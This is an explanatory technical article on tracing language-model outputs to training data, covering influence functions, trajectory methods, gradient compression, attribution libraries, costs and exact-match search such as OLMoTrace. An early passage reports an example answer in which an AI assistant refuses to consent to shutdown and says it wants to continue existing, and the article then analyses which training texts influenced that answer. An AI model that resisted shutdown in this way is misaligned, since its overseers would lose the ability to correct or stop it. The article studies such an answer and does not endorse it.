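Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Until then, nobody had computed influence functions for a model with more than 300 million. The target score was the log-probability of a given answer, and the sources were training sequences of 512 tokens. For most answers, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the training data. Liu and colleagues have since used their library dattri-LLM to run gradient-based attribution on a model with 110 billion weights.

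Influence was concentrated in a small share of the sequences rather than in single texts. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. For the eight answers whose scores the researchers plotted in detail, no single sequence would have raised the log-probability of the whole answer by more than 1, and few would have raised it by more than 0.1. For famous quotations, however, the highest-scoring sequences all contained the quotation itself.

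For larger models, the top training sequences were related to the output more abstractly. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. The smallest model's top sequences shared phrases with this answer, and one was a political article about a government's "right to continue existing". The largest model's top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew not to leave.

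Several choices limit what these matches can explain. A larger, fine-tuned assistant had written many of the answers, so their scores describe what made them likely under smaller pretrained models, not why the assistant wrote them. The calculation covered only the feed-forward blocks. Grosse and colleagues excluded sequences from most of their displays if the influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because such sequences often looked irrelevant. Among language models, they compared EK-FAC with the response function only on the smallest, but the most abstract matches appeared in the largest.

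Their most surprising result concerned word order. They made up a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and scored how much invented training sentences influenced the name. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the words about the presidency didn't change it, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a translation from English into Mandarin, a sequence of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116. With each pair reversed, the influence was 0.030, hardly more than that of the Mandarin text alone (0.020).

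An influence function describes only small changes to a finished model, so actual training might have overcome this. The following month, Berglund and colleagues tested that possibility by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" did not become more likely to produce A when given B, which is consistent with the influence scores. They named this failure the reversal curse.

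### Training tokens the model predicts with confidence

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual way of scoring training texts often gave low ranks to documents that stated the right fact. They tested this by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one.

The cause is the same factor $1 - p$ that shrinks prompt gradients, where $p$ is now the model's probability for a training token. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it have probabilities near 1 and gradients near zero, so they add almost nothing to the document's score. Tokens the model never learned to predict keep large gradients. Averaging over the whole document then hides the few tokens that state the fact.

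Yu and colleagues replaced the loss $-\log p$ with the negative log-odds, $-\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor $1 - p$. For a training token with a probability of 0.99, this makes the gradient 100 times as large. In one case, the change moved the correct document from rank 582 of 1,000 to first place. Adding up the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document helped further. If useful evidence is often in only a few tokens, the filter that Grosse and colleagues used for their displays may have hidden some real sources along with the irrelevant ones.

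### Adding up steps along the training run

An influence function uses only the final weights. Trajectory methods also use the steps that led to them. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from a single step of gradient descent. A step on example $z_m$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z_m)$. The loss on the answer $q$ then falls by about $\eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z_m)$. Adding up these drops over every step that used the example would take too long, so TracIn uses a set $C$ of saved checkpoints:

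$$\text{TracIn}(z_m, q) = \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_m, \theta_t).$$

TracIn is easy to implement because it needs no curvature matrix. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that many people use only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to comparing two gradients. The paper also notes that unusual examples with very large gradients can get too much credit.

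TracIn also leaves out what later steps do to the effect of an earlier one. Suppose we fit the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by taking one step on each in that order, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current number. If the target score is simply the final $\theta$, TracIn with a checkpoint before every step gives each example the size of its own step:

| Example | $\theta$ after the step | Size of the step | Share left at the end | True effect on the final $\theta$ |
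|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 3.625 | 2.375 | 1 | 2.375 |

The true effect is how much the final value falls if we skip that step. Every later step halves the effect of the earlier ones, so TracIn's estimate for the first example is four times too large.

SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, includes this fading. The predicted rise in the loss on $q$ when we leave $z_m$ out of step $t$ is

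$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s)\right] \nabla L(z_m, \theta_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $H_s$ is the curvature matrix at step $s$. In the example, each later step contributes a factor of $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Computing the product exactly requires the weights from every step. For a billion weights at two bytes each and 100,000 steps, they would fill 200 terabytes.

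### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce this to a handful of checkpoints (six in their experiments). Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The long product then has a simple form. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an influence function multiplies the example's gradient by $1/\sigma$. Over a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, SOURCE multiplies it by

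$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\eta K = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, both factors are about 1, because the weights had time to converge in that direction. If $\sigma = 0.01$, the influence function's factor is 100 and SOURCE's is 9.5, because the weights had moved only about a tenth of the way to the minimum when the segment ended. SOURCE therefore doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

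SOURCE can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. Developers usually pretrain a language model on general text and then fine-tune it on other data, after which its weights may no longer be optimal for the pretraining text. An influence function computed over both datasets at once assumes the weights are still optimal for it. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

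### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It treats the whole training run as a function from the weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ given to the examples (all 1 in the original run) to the target score. It then works backward from the score through every training step to get the derivative with respect to each $w_i$. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

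An algorithm called REPLAY avoids storing every step by keeping only some of the intermediate states and recomputing the rest from them when needed. In practice, one answer takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on instruction data with a random 1% of the examples removed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, a method that compresses gradients with random projections, did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the older methods. The predictions were less accurate when up to 20% of the data was removed, because they still assume that the loss changes linearly as examples are removed.

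These results suggest that the older methods did badly mainly because they computed the derivative poorly. A derivative that accounts for the whole training run can very accurately predict the effect of removing a small part of the data. Part of the gap may arise because the test concerned one particular run with its random choices fixed, while earlier methods are designed to estimate average behavior over many runs.

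MAGIC works only if training is smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Standard training often isn't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that it usually becomes smooth enough after a few hundred steps, so they suggest treating the model's weights at that point as the start of training. MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those first steps.

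*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to explain many answers together, but doesn't help with a single answer. One backward run can produce any weighted sum of several answers' scores, so the paper's methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose a few informative sums and estimate the individual scores from them.

### Where trajectory methods go wrong

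In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the errors of trajectory methods. They left single examples out of a training update, completed the run, and compared the actual change in loss on other texts with the change SGD-influence predicted. They distinguish three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and numerical noise such as rounding. The numerical noise was small.

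The largest mismatch came from the optimizer. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all current language models with AdamW. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. Leaving out one example changes both averages and therefore many later steps. AdamW-influence, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, tracks the change in the weights and in both averages. It takes about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison:

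| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps move the weights further from the point where the method computed the slope. It also grew with the number of steps left in the run, because each step adds its own error. At the very end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

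For language models, this suggests that scores are most reliable for a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate and least reliable for texts from early in pretraining. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula to estimate each example's error without retraining. On small image classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors, so an analyst could use them to decide which scores to distrust.

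The experiments were small. The two language models trained on about a thousand examples or fewer, and the method tracked only random subsets of their weights to save memory. Full pretraining takes far more steps, and the straight-line error may also be far larger.

### Nudging the model toward and away from the output

DABGO, which Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) present in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverses the calculation. It measures how training on the output would change the model's loss on the training examples:

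1. Start from the trained model and take ten gradient steps that make the output more likely.
2. Start again from the trained model and take ten steps that make the output less likely.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both altered models.
4. Rank the examples by the absolute difference between their two losses.

The reversal works because influence is symmetric to first order. A step away from the output $\hat{x}$ changes the weights by $\alpha F^{-1} \nabla L(\hat{x})$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $F$ is a rough stand-in for the curvature matrix with one number per weight. The loss on a training example then changes by about

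$$\alpha\, \nabla L(z_m)^\top F^{-1} \nabla L(\hat{x}).$$

Apart from constants, this is the influence function with $F$ in place of $H$. DABGO computes a similar quantity without needing a gradient for each training example, but it still has to run the whole training set through two models for every output. Because it takes the absolute difference, an example that made the output less likely can also get a high score.

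Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models of the GPT-2 type, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the Wikipedia model described a civilization "centered on the city of Rome", and DABGO's top example contained that phrase. To compare methods, they took each method's top examples, trained the model on them for one more step and measured how much the output's probability changed, as a percentage of its original value:

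| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 2% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 159% | 57% | 76% | 103% |
| Text-embedding search (Gecko) | 44% | 30% | 128% | 216% |
| TrackStar (projected gradients) | 4% | 9% | 62% | 56% |
| DABGO | 134% | 78% | 98% | 355% |

DABGO did best with ten examples but not with one. The test may favor DABGO because both the test and DABGO's score count changes in either direction. TrackStar also ran without one of its usual corrections. In the test on books, even random examples changed the probability by about half, so a moderate change there is weak evidence that a method found influential examples.

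Using both directions, as DABGO does, worked better than using only one. With the top three Wikipedia examples, the change was 101% for DABGO, 83% when Berdoz and colleagues used only the steps away from the output, and 23% when they used only the steps toward it. When they retrained the Gutenberg model without each method's top examples, the loss on the outputs rose most for DABGO, but they averaged over only four outputs.

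### This model or the average model

If we train twice on the same data with different random starting weights or a different order of examples, we get two different models. An example's contribution can therefore mean its effect in the one model that produced the answer or its average effect across all the models such training might produce.

The answers can differ a lot. In the three-step run on 1, 2 and 6, skipping 6 lowers the final value by 2.375. If 6 had come first, skipping it would have lowered the value by only 0.75, because the two later steps would have shrunk its effect. The average drop over all six orders is 1.5, which equals the shift in the exact mean only by coincidence. Someone explaining why this run ended at 3.625 needs the 2.375 figure, while someone deciding whether to include 6 in future training runs needs the average.

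Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging exact single-model effects over many random seeds gives the effect on the average model, but the average doesn't determine the effect on any one model. For a large language model, there is usually just one run, so an average over seeds is out of reach except as an approximation. Explaining that run has its own requirement, which is a record of what happened in it:

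| Method | What the scores describe | What the developer must have kept, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | The finished model's reaction to a small push | Final weights |
| DABGO | The finished model's reaction to a small push | Final weights |
| TracIn with checkpoints | This run's steps, without later fading | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
| SOURCE | The average model, approximately | About six checkpoints and the training settings |
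| AdamW-influence | This run, to first order | The order of the data, gradients and optimizer states for every step |
| MAGIC | This run, to first order | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly, including random seeds |

TracIn is harder to classify than the other methods. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the version that tracks every training step almost always gives two identical training examples different scores, because they appear at different times in training. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which brings it closer to the average over training orders.

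Explaining a deployed model's harmful answer calls for attribution specific to that model, and MAGIC or AdamW-influence suits this best if the training records exist. For paying authors, an average over training runs is easier to defend, since an author's share would otherwise depend on when a random shuffle happened to place the text. Most open models come with final weights and at best a few checkpoints, so an outsider can estimate how the finished model would respond to a small change, but not how it would have turned out if its developer had left a text out.

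## The cost of searching a training set

Most methods for tracing an answer to training data compare the answer's gradient with the gradient of every training example. A gradient contains one number per weight. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. The gradients of a million examples would take up 16 petabytes, and a pretraining corpus has far more examples than that.

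Computing the gradients again for each new answer avoids storing them but is slow. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that computing gradients for a whole training set costs about as much as training on it once, often more than $1 million for a language model.

The usual solution is to compute each gradient once, compress it and store the result. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 224 linear layers. If we compress each layer's gradient to a 64-by-64 grid, each example takes 224 × 4,096 = 917,504 numbers, or about 1.8 megabytes. A million examples take 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one disk.

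### Random projection

In a random projection, each number in the compressed gradient is the sum of all the original numbers, each multiplied by a random sign. For example, the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have a dot product of $6 - 1 = 5$. With the signs $(+, +)$, the sums are 4 and 1, and their product is 4. With $(+, -)$, the sums are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The average of 4 and 6 is 5, the true dot product.

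A real projection uses far fewer sign patterns than there are weights, so the average is only approximate. With $k$ patterns, the typical error for two nearly unrelated gradients is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of their lengths, or 1.6% of that product for 4,096 patterns. This error is enough to push some irrelevant examples up the ranking in a large corpus. Under the simplifying assumptions in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a projection that keeps one number for every hundred weights shrinks an example's influence on itself to about a hundredth, but shrinks the upper limit on an unrelated example's score only to about a tenth. A projection that is too small can therefore hide the examples that mattered.

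Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built an attribution method around random projection:

1. Treat the trained model as a linear function of its weights near their final values, so that each example's gradient can represent it.
2. Project every gradient to $k$ numbers. Call the result $\phi_i$ for training example $i$ and $\phi$ for the answer.
3. Score each example by $\phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients and $p_i$ is the model's probability for the example's correct output.
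4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Move every score toward zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The matrix $\Phi^\top \Phi$ replaces the curvature matrix and has only 17 million entries when $k = 4{,}096$. Developers usually train a large language model only once, but Park and colleagues note that checkpoints from a single run can be used in place of the separate models.

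The random numbers also take up space. Projecting 300 million weights to 1,024 numbers requires 307 billion random numbers, which take up over a terabyte at four bytes each. For 8 billion weights and about 4,000 numbers, Choe and colleagues give a figure of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, needs only about one gigabyte, because it projects the two lists used to compute each layer's gradient (the layer's inputs and its output gradients) instead of the gradient itself. LoGra shortens each list separately, for example from 4,096 numbers to 64, multiplies the short lists to get a 64-by-64 grid, and adds up the grids over all tokens, without ever building the full gradient.

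Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, save more work by discarding most of the gradient before projecting it. Their version for linear layers, FactGraSS, works like this for a 64-by-64 result:

1. Keep a random 128 of the layer's inputs and a random 128 of its output gradients.
2. Multiply them to get a 128-by-128 grid, adding up over tokens.
3. Add each of the grid's 16,384 entries, with a random sign, to one of 4,096 totals.

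On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed the gradients of about 74,000 tokens per second and LoGra about 27,000. But the whole process of computing and saving the compressed gradients was only 18% faster with FactGraSS (8,681 tokens per second against 7,367). Running the model forward and backward now takes most of the time, so faster compression can't save much more.

Hu and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the amount of storage, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. These are linear datamodeling scores (LDS):

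| Numbers stored per layer | Random entries only | FactGraSS | LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.119 |
| 1,024 | 0.148 | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| 4,096 | 0.239 | 0.236 | 0.234 |

Storing 16 times as many numbers roughly doubled the scores. With 4,096 numbers per layer, keeping a random selection of the gradient's entries did as well as either projection, and nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

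### Keeping a gradient as two factors

The two lists can also save space without losing accuracy. For a text of $T$ tokens and a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the lists contain $T(N_i + N_o)$ numbers and the full gradient contains $N_i N_o$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the lists are smaller if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens they take a quarter of the space, but a million examples would still take petabytes, so the lists are more useful during the computation than for long-term storage.

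The dot product of two gradients can come straight from the lists. If $a_t$ and $g_t$ are the inputs and output gradients at token $t$ of one text, and $a'_s$ and $g'_s$ are those at token $s$ of another, it equals

$$\sum_{t} \sum_{s} (a_t \cdot a'_s)(g_t \cdot g'_s).$$

For two texts of 512 tokens, this takes about 2 billion multiplications per 4,096-by-4,096 layer. Building one full gradient takes 8.6 billion, but each comparison after that takes only 17 million. If the answers' gradients are already built, building a training example's full gradient therefore saves computation when it will be compared with five or more answers. dattri-LLM, the library by Liu and colleagues, estimates the computation both ways for each layer and uses the method that needs less. For a gradient that LoGra has already shortened to 64 by 64, the lists take less space than the grid only for texts shorter than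 32 tokens, so it usually makes sense to store the grid.

### Reusing gradients and filtering candidates

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC, the curvature approximation from the previous section, on Llama-3-8B and a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC uses full gradients, which are too large to store, so it must recompute them all for each batch of answers. Explaining 256 answers this way would take 11,300 hours on an A100 graphics card. At LoGra's measured speeds, building the index takes about 59 hours, and explaining 256 answers then takes less than two. LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in tests on small models.

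Compressed training gradients can be reused for new answers only if the compression doesn't depend on the answer. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of their answers instead, so they had to compute all the training gradients again for every new set of answers.

Another way to save work is to search the corpus for likely candidates and compute gradients only for those. Grosse and colleagues did this for some searches with TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with the answer. At LoGra's speed, computing gradients for 10,000 candidates of 512 tokens takes 18 minutes on one A100 and requires no stored index. But as Choe and colleagues warn, the filter can miss influential texts that are related in meaning but share few words. In the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top matches were often of this kind. A filtered search therefore can't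 rule out that a text outside the candidates was more influential.

### TrackStar's search of a pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a whole pretraining corpus without filtering it. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, a collection of web pages with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, represents a passage or an answer $z$ by

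$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

which it computes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(z)$.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, $\sqrt{V}$, which the optimizer already estimated during training.
3. Group the gradient into 16 blocks and project each to 64 by 64 numbers ($P$), for a total of 65,536.
4. Correct for curvature with the matrix $R$. TrackStar estimates $R$ partly from the answers themselves, so that whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template, counts for less.
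5. Scale the result to length 1.

A passage's score is the dot product of its list and the answer's list. Scaling to length 1 matters because long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients. To test the rankings, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured the rise in the answer's probability. The average rise was 0.04% without steps 4 and 5, 1.95% with scaling alone and 2.11% with both.

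The index took 87 terabytes. For the models with 154 million and 1 billion weights, results had almost stopped improving at 65,536 numbers per passage. Results for the 8-billion-weight model were still improving, but there was not enough memory for a larger index.

### What the libraries can do

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library with the first public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Choe and colleagues released the LogIX software with LoGra, and Kronfluence specializes in EK-FAC.

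| Library | Main methods | Reuses stored training gradients | Splits a model across graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | EK-FAC | No | Yes |
| LogIX | LoGra, with several curvature approximations | Yes | No |
| Bergson | MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC, TrackStar | Yes | Yes |
| dattri-LLM | TracIn, EK-FAC, AdamW-influence | Yes | Yes |

Bergson can also score training examples against a fixed list of answers as it processes them, keeping only the scores. This needs no compression and almost no storage, but scoring a new answer requires another pass over the data. For MAGIC, Bergson offers both the original algorithm, which needs little disk space, and a new one that does less computation but saves more intermediate states, about 100 for a run of 10,000 steps. Neither Bergson nor Kronfluence can attribute through the experts of mixture-of-experts models when those experts are in the format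 that recent software uses.

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the four libraries on four H200 graphics cards. On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest competitor. These are the speeds for EK-FAC, in sequences of 512 tokens per second, with a dash where the library ran out of memory:

| Library | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 110 billion |
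|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 337 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 49.9 | 24.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Kronfluence | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Bergson | 2.9 | 0.5 | – | – |

The comparison with LogIX is the fairest because dattri-LLM and LogIX both compressed the gradients to 64 by 64 per layer, while Kronfluence and Bergson estimated the curvature at full size. When Liu and colleagues ran a small model on a single card with equal batch sizes and no compression, dattri-LLM was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence on the curvature-based methods.

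They also checked the scores against retraining. They trained each of three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other texts. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured changes, with the seconds needed to explain all 64 texts on one B200 card:

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
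|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | Out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| EK-FAC in dattri-LLM, compressed | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
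| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

The difference between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to show that either method is better. The more useful result is that keeping 8,192 random gradient entries per layer, and averaging over ten such selections, made AdamW-influence 40 times faster on GPT-2 and lowered the correlation by less than 10%. But the largest model in this test had 7 billion weights, and the training runs lasted 16 steps. The speeds at 110 billion weights show that the computation is feasible but don't measure the accuracy of its scores.

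Quirke and colleagues found larger gaps between methods when they removed groups of examples from GPT-2's fine-tuning data. The LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the available compute allows. Yu and colleagues found that methods that need less compute can also miss the documents from which a model learned a fact.

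### One-off costs and costs per answer

An index has a one-off cost for computing the gradients, a running cost for storing them and a cost for each search. The table shows these costs, calculated from LoGra's measured speeds for Llama-3-8B and the 2024 cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote, $4 an hour for an A100 and 3 cents an hour for a terabyte of storage. The last column multiplies the costs by 15,000 to cover 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's pretraining corpus.

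| | 1 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the index, once | 59 hours, $240 | 890,000 hours, $3.5 million |
| Store it for a year | 3.5 terabytes, $920 | 53 petabytes, $14 million |
| Explain 4 answers | 1.4 hours, $5 | 20,000 hours, $81,000 |
| Explain 256 answers together | 1.8 hours, $7 | 26,000 hours, $105,000 |

Explaining four answers costs almost as much as explaining 256, because reading the index from disk takes most of the time. In batches of 256, each answer costs about $410 with the large corpus. Approximate nearest-neighbor search, which Bergson supports, can lower the cost by examining only the most promising parts of the index, though it may miss some high-scoring examples.

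The index has to be built only once, but building it takes longer for larger models. At dattri-LLM's measured speed for 110 billion weights, indexing 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million hours on one H200, or 24 days on 10,000 of them. A company that trains frontier models has that many GPUs and has already run at least one pass over the same data, so it could afford to build the index. It could also afford to search the index after a serious incident, but not for every answer its chatbot gives, which paying authors per answer would require. A university group or a small regulator could rarely afford the index, and usually couldn't get the data either.

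At LoGra's speed, indexing a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples of 512 tokens each for an 8-billion-weight model takes three hours on one A100 and costs about $12.

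## Text matching and models built to be traced

Searching a training corpus for text that resembles an answer takes far less computation than estimating the effect of each training example. The search needs no gradients, so it can cover trillions of tokens. It finds related text but doesn't measure whether that text influenced the answer.

### Word overlap and similar representations

BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores a document $d$ by the words it shares with a query $q$, here the answer:

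$$\text{BM25}(d, q) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\, \frac{f\,(k_1 + 1)}{f + k_1 (1 - b + b\,\ell)}.$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length divided by the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. The weight $\text{IDF}(w)$ is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio between the number of documents in the corpus and the number that contain $w$. In a corpus of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and one found in 100,000 gets 2.3. Each additional occurrence of a word adds less than the one before, so in a document of average length, with $k_1 = 1.5$, five occurrences add only 1.9 times as much as one.

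BM25 needs no access to the model. In the Wikipedia test of DABGO, the text that BM25 ranked first changed the output's probability more than the texts that the gradient methods ranked first did. But BM25 misses paraphrases, such as "The firm relocated to Germany's capital" for "The office moved to Berlin", because they share almost no words with the original.

Comparing a model's hidden states for two texts can find paraphrases. We run both texts through the model, average the hidden states over each text's tokens, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. Texts on the same topic usually score high even if their wording differs.

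Comparing representations also gives two texts a high score when they are similar but contradict each other. "The office moved to Munich" closely resembles "The office moved to Berlin", but training on it could make "Berlin" less likely. Comparing gradients can detect this, because their dot product also depends on whether the two texts push the model's prediction in the same direction, which a comparison of representations leaves out.

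### OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OLMoTrace for its OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches all of a model's training data for exact matches with the model's output. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that means searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

The search is fast because of an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "the office moved to Berlin in May". The sorted list is:

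1. Berlin in May
2. in May
3. May
4. moved to Berlin in May
5. office moved to Berlin in May
6. the office moved to Berlin in May
7. to Berlin in May

Suppose a model writes "she moved to Berlin last year". To find the longest match starting at "moved", we look up where "moved to Berlin last year" would go in the list, which is between entries 4 and 5. One of these two neighbors must begin with the longest match, which here is "moved to Berlin", so each starting position in the answer needs only one lookup. The real index consists of parts with up to 500 billion tokens each, and finding a place in a sorted list of that length takes about 39 comparisons.

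OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. Find every span that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A span can't start or end in the middle of a word, and it can contain a full stop or line break only at its end.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of each span's tokens in the training data, and keep the spans with the smallest products. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
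3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the prompt and answer together as the query.

The second step favors long spans and rare words. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

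In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors, no graphics card and 40 terabytes of fast disks. A human expert rated the relevance of the retrieved documents from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.90 and the top five 1.43. These ratings came from an early version and measure only whether a document is on the same topic as the conversation.

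Ai2 released OLMoTrace in its online Playground in April 2025, as Liu (2025) announced in *Going beyond open data*. Liu and colleagues presented it at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, and released its core code under an open license. Anyone with a model's full training data can build the same kind of index. Researchers were still comparing new methods with OLMoTrace in May 2026.

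### What a match shows

A match shows that the model could have learned the words from the training data, but not that the answer depended on any of the matching documents. Suppose a model writes "mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell", a phrase that appears in 5,000 training documents. The phrase can easily pass the second step, because "mitochondria" and "powerhouse" are rare words even though the phrase is common. OLMoTrace then retrieves ten of the 5,000 documents at random. Removing any one of them from the training data would change almost nothing. Even removing all 5,000 might not change the answer's meaning, since many other texts make the same point in different words.

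A match is stronger evidence if the span is long, unusual and found in only one document. A private phone number or a paragraph of a little-known novel is hard for a model to produce unless the text was in its training data or prompt. Even then, the direct test would be to retrain the model without the document.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for what it says. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire that the researchers would not scientifically call a match the cause, although the connection makes intuitive sense. In one of their own examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10. The calculation and its result, 210, appear word for word in the training data, but the model may have learned the formula from thousands of other calculations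 instead of memorizing this one.

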